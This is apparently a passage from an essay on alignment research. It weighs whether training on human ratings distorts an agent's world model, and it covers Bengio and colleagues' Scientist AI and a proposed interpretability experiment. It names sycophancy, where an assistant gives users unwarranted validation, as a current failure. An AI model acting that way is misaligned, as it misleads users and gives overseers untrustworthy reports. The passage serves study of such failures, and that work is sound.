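For a capable agent, then, a cut would protect the world model, which was in less danger than the model of human judgement. People would also need to read the world model's estimates directly, without relying on a component that learned from ratings what to say. The theorems do not rule this out, because they cover training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from methods that examine a network's internal workings.

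They also say that their analysis applies to systems like Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor has to express its hidden reasoning in ordinary-language statements that contribute to its accuracy during training. People could then inspect the reasoning, or ask directly about a fact as well as about what someone would say. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because a network might hold information that it cannot express in words.

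These results are theoretical and do not show how ratings affect current language models. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, in which an assistant gives users unwarranted validation, as a current failure. But a sycophantic answer does not show whether the model's internal estimate has moved toward the user's opinion. An experiment could test this with questions that have known answers but that raters often get wrong. Researchers would use the network's internal activity to estimate what it represents as true, before and after training on ratings, and compare this with its answers. If only the answers changed, a cut would add little, and the effort should go into reading the world model. If the internal estimates also moved toward the raters' mistakes, that would be a reason to keep ratings away from the world model during training.
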